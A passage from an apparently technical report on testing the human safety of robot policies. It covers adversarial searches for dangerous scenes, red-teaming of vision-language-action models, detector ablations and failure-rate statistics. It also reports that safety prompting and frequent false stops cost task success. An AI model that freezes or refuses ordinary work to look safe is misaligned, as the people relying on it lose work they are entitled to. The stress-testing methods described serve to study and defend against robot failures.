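Running these comparisons on random scenes could miss serious failures, which may require a rare combination of conditions. Suppose a robot hits someone only if the person reaches in at one specific moment out of 100, in one specific pose out of 20, while hidden in one specific way out of 50. Only one random scene in 100,000 would have all three, so 10,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

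An automated search uses the margin $\rho$ from each run to choose the next. A run in which the arm nearly broke the rule is a better starting point than one in which it stayed well clear. From there, the search can shift the person's timing by a tenth of a second, raise an elbow or move a cupboard door, and keep whichever change lowers the margin.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) did this for factories in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*. Their simulated worker carries parts to a robot arm while a mobile robot takes the finished ones away. The worker can do things in the wrong order, walk faster or slower, and put parts in odd places. Six steps with four possible actions each make 4,096 sequences, of which only 266 are physically possible. The search begins with those closest to the normal routine, since small mistakes are likelier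 than bizarre ones, and scores the danger in each run by its worst moment:

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the robot is slower than } v_{\text{crit}}\\ e^{-d} & \text{if it is faster but not touching the worker}\\ 1+F/F_{\max} & \text{if it is faster and touching the worker}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the worker, $F$ the contact force and $F_{\max}$ the limit for that part of the body. With 500 simulations, the search found an average of 34.0 dangerous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random testing. With 300, it did no better than random testing (16.9 against 17.2). The researchers had planted safety flaws for the search to find, so dangerous sequences may be harder to find in real systems.

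The score also doesn't account for harmful slow movements, which would matter in a home. Huck and colleagues suggest 0.25 m/s as a typical value for $v_{\text{crit}}$, and any slower movement counts as harmless. The score would not guide a search toward cases such as a gripper slowly crushing a finger. Using the contact rule's margin as well would fix this.

Newer searches target VLA models directly. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) trained a second model to predict which scenes would make a policy fail, and favoured scenes that were both risky and unlike earlier ones. On the selected scenes, GR00T N1.6's success rate at picking up objects fell from 64.4% to 34.7%. Those scenes were chosen to be difficult, so the lower figure doesn't estimate how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

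A search may also find the same weakness repeatedly. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. Their method varies 25 features of a scene, including the lighting, the camera and the objects' positions. It sorts scenes by the policy's internal activations at the start of the run and looks for the highest failure rate within each group. Scenes in which all four attempts fail get no credit, because the researchers want some successes to train on. A search for danger to people should give those scenes the most credit.

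Both of these searches look for failed tasks rather than harm to people. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) comes closer to searching for harm. It trains a simulated person to provoke unsafe situations and tests this method on six industrial workplaces. The simulated person can learn behaviour that no robot could avoid, such as diving into its arm from ten centimetres away. One remedy is to replay each failure with a controller that receives the person's exact position, like the informed expert in HARP-Bench. If that controller avoids the person, the robot under test could have done better. If it can't, the failure may still be a reason to make the arm slower or softer.

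### Switching off the person detector

A robot may pass all these tests because its policy makes it keep its distance from people, or because a detector and filter correct the policy when it doesn't. To find out which, testers can make the detector report that nobody is there and repeat the test that replaces an object with a person. If the robot still gives the person more room than it gave the object, the extra room comes from the policy. If it doesn't, the detector is the only thing keeping the robot from getting too close.

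For a policy with no separate detector, testers can erase the person from the camera images while leaving them in the simulated room. If the robot stays as far from the person as before, that distance didn't depend on seeing them. The robot may have learned a wide path that happened to suit the test. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studies a related question, using probes to find what a robot policy has encoded and paired replays to see whether that information changes its actions.

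Multiplying the policy's failure rate in these tests by the detector's miss rate can understate the danger, because a blanket that hides a person from the detector may also hide them from the policy. Testers should therefore collect scenes that the detector actually misses and test the policy on them.

Late detections need a separate test. A detector that reports every person half a second late may have a miss rate of zero, but in the earlier worked example that delay increases the robot's required separation by about a metre. All these tests should use simulation or a mannequin because they deliberately remove a protection.

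### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without breaking a rule. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

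| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the robot fails less than about 3% of the time. Song and colleagues' π0.5 pulled back from people all 92 times, but its true failure rate could still have been as high as 3.2%. At one minute per trial, three million trials would take one robot almost six years of continuous work. The industrial target is stricter still because it applies per hour. Demonstrating it by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about four months for a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night.

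After one failure, the data still give a limit, but it rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If the developer then fixes the fault, the count should start again with new scenes, because passing the old ones may show only that the robot has learned them. The calculation should also exclude failures found by a search, which show what can go wrong, because a failure rate has to be estimated from scenes drawn at random from the conditions the robot will meet.

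The trials must be independent as well, and repeated trials with the same person usually aren't. If $m$ trials with each person have a correlation of $c$, then $n$ trials are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

With ten people, 100 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate is then around 3% rather than 0.3%. Recruiting 100 people for ten trials each would lower it to about 0.6%.

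### Counting false stops and finished tasks

A robot that never moves would pass every contact test, so a safety result means little without the task success rate and the number of false stops. In IS-Bench, GPT-4o's task success fell from 81.3% to 53.8% when a prompt told it to reason about dangers first. The share of completed tasks that were safe rose from 42% to 63%, but the share of all tasks completed safely stayed at 33.8%.

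Robots that navigate industrial sites have a similar problem. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a search for difficult scenes at the robot maker ANYbotics. In an L-shaped corridor, robots reached their goal safely in only 23.1% of tests. Emergency stops by the collision safety layer accounted for 52.9% of the failures, and a count of collisions alone would have left them out.

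Freezing also weakens the statistical evidence. If a robot stands still in 60 of 100 clean trials, only the other 40 test whether it can avoid people while moving. The highest plausible failure rate based on those 40 is 7.2%, more than twice the 3.0% calculated from all 100.

To measure false stops, testers need scenes with no people but with something that resembles a person, such as a coat on a hook or a lump of pillows. They should report false stops per hour, as well as task success with and without people nearby. Developers should choose the robot's settings before testing begins and keep them for every test. Otherwise, they could use a cautious setting for the contact tests and a less cautious one for the task tests, and report a combination of results that no single setting achieved.

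### Simulation, mannequins and real people

Only simulation can supply millions of trials, and it can put a child in the path of a moving arm without hurting anyone. But a robot that is safe in simulation can still be dangerous outside it. Huck and colleagues warn that real hazards may not appear in a model that is too simple, and their simulated worker couldn't wander off the expected path. Fan and colleagues note that their simulator smooths out brief impacts, so it may understate the peak force of a blow. Engineers who reviewed the ANYbotics tests objected that real obstacles are rarely as uniform as the simulated cubes and cylinders.

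Running more simulated trials doesn't solve this. Suppose that once in 10,000 approaches, a person does something that always leads to contact, and the simulator never includes it. Three million simulated runs without contact would suggest a contact rate below one in a million, when the real rate is at least 100 in a million. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates industrial scenes for testing robots, acknowledges that nobody has exhaustively tested whether results across such scenes predict real performance.

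Mannequins allow tests with real cameras, motors and collisions. Testers can put a mannequin under a blanket or behind a counter, and force sensors in its forearm can measure a blow. But an ordinary mannequin is cold, doesn't flinch and may not be classified as a person by the robot's detector. Before relying on one, testers should show the robot a mannequin and a person in the same pose from a safe distance, and check that it responds to both the same way. If the detector recognises the mannequin more easily than the person, the tests will make the robot look safer than it is.

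Trials with people should come last, with informed volunteers, a slow and lightly built arm, strict force limits and someone ready to stop the arm. A few hundred such trials can't demonstrate a very low failure rate, but they can show whether the simulator is wrong. Testers could stage the same 300 scenes in simulation and in reality, using mannequins wherever contact is likely. If the simulator predicts that the robot will come too close in 2% of the scenes, testers should expect about six cases in reality. Eighteen would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and would mean the simulated failure rates are too low.

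Small trials on real hardware can also confirm that a problem exists without measuring it precisely. Fan and colleagues tested two of their eight kinds of condition on a small physical robot arm, and 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. That is 15%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 34%.
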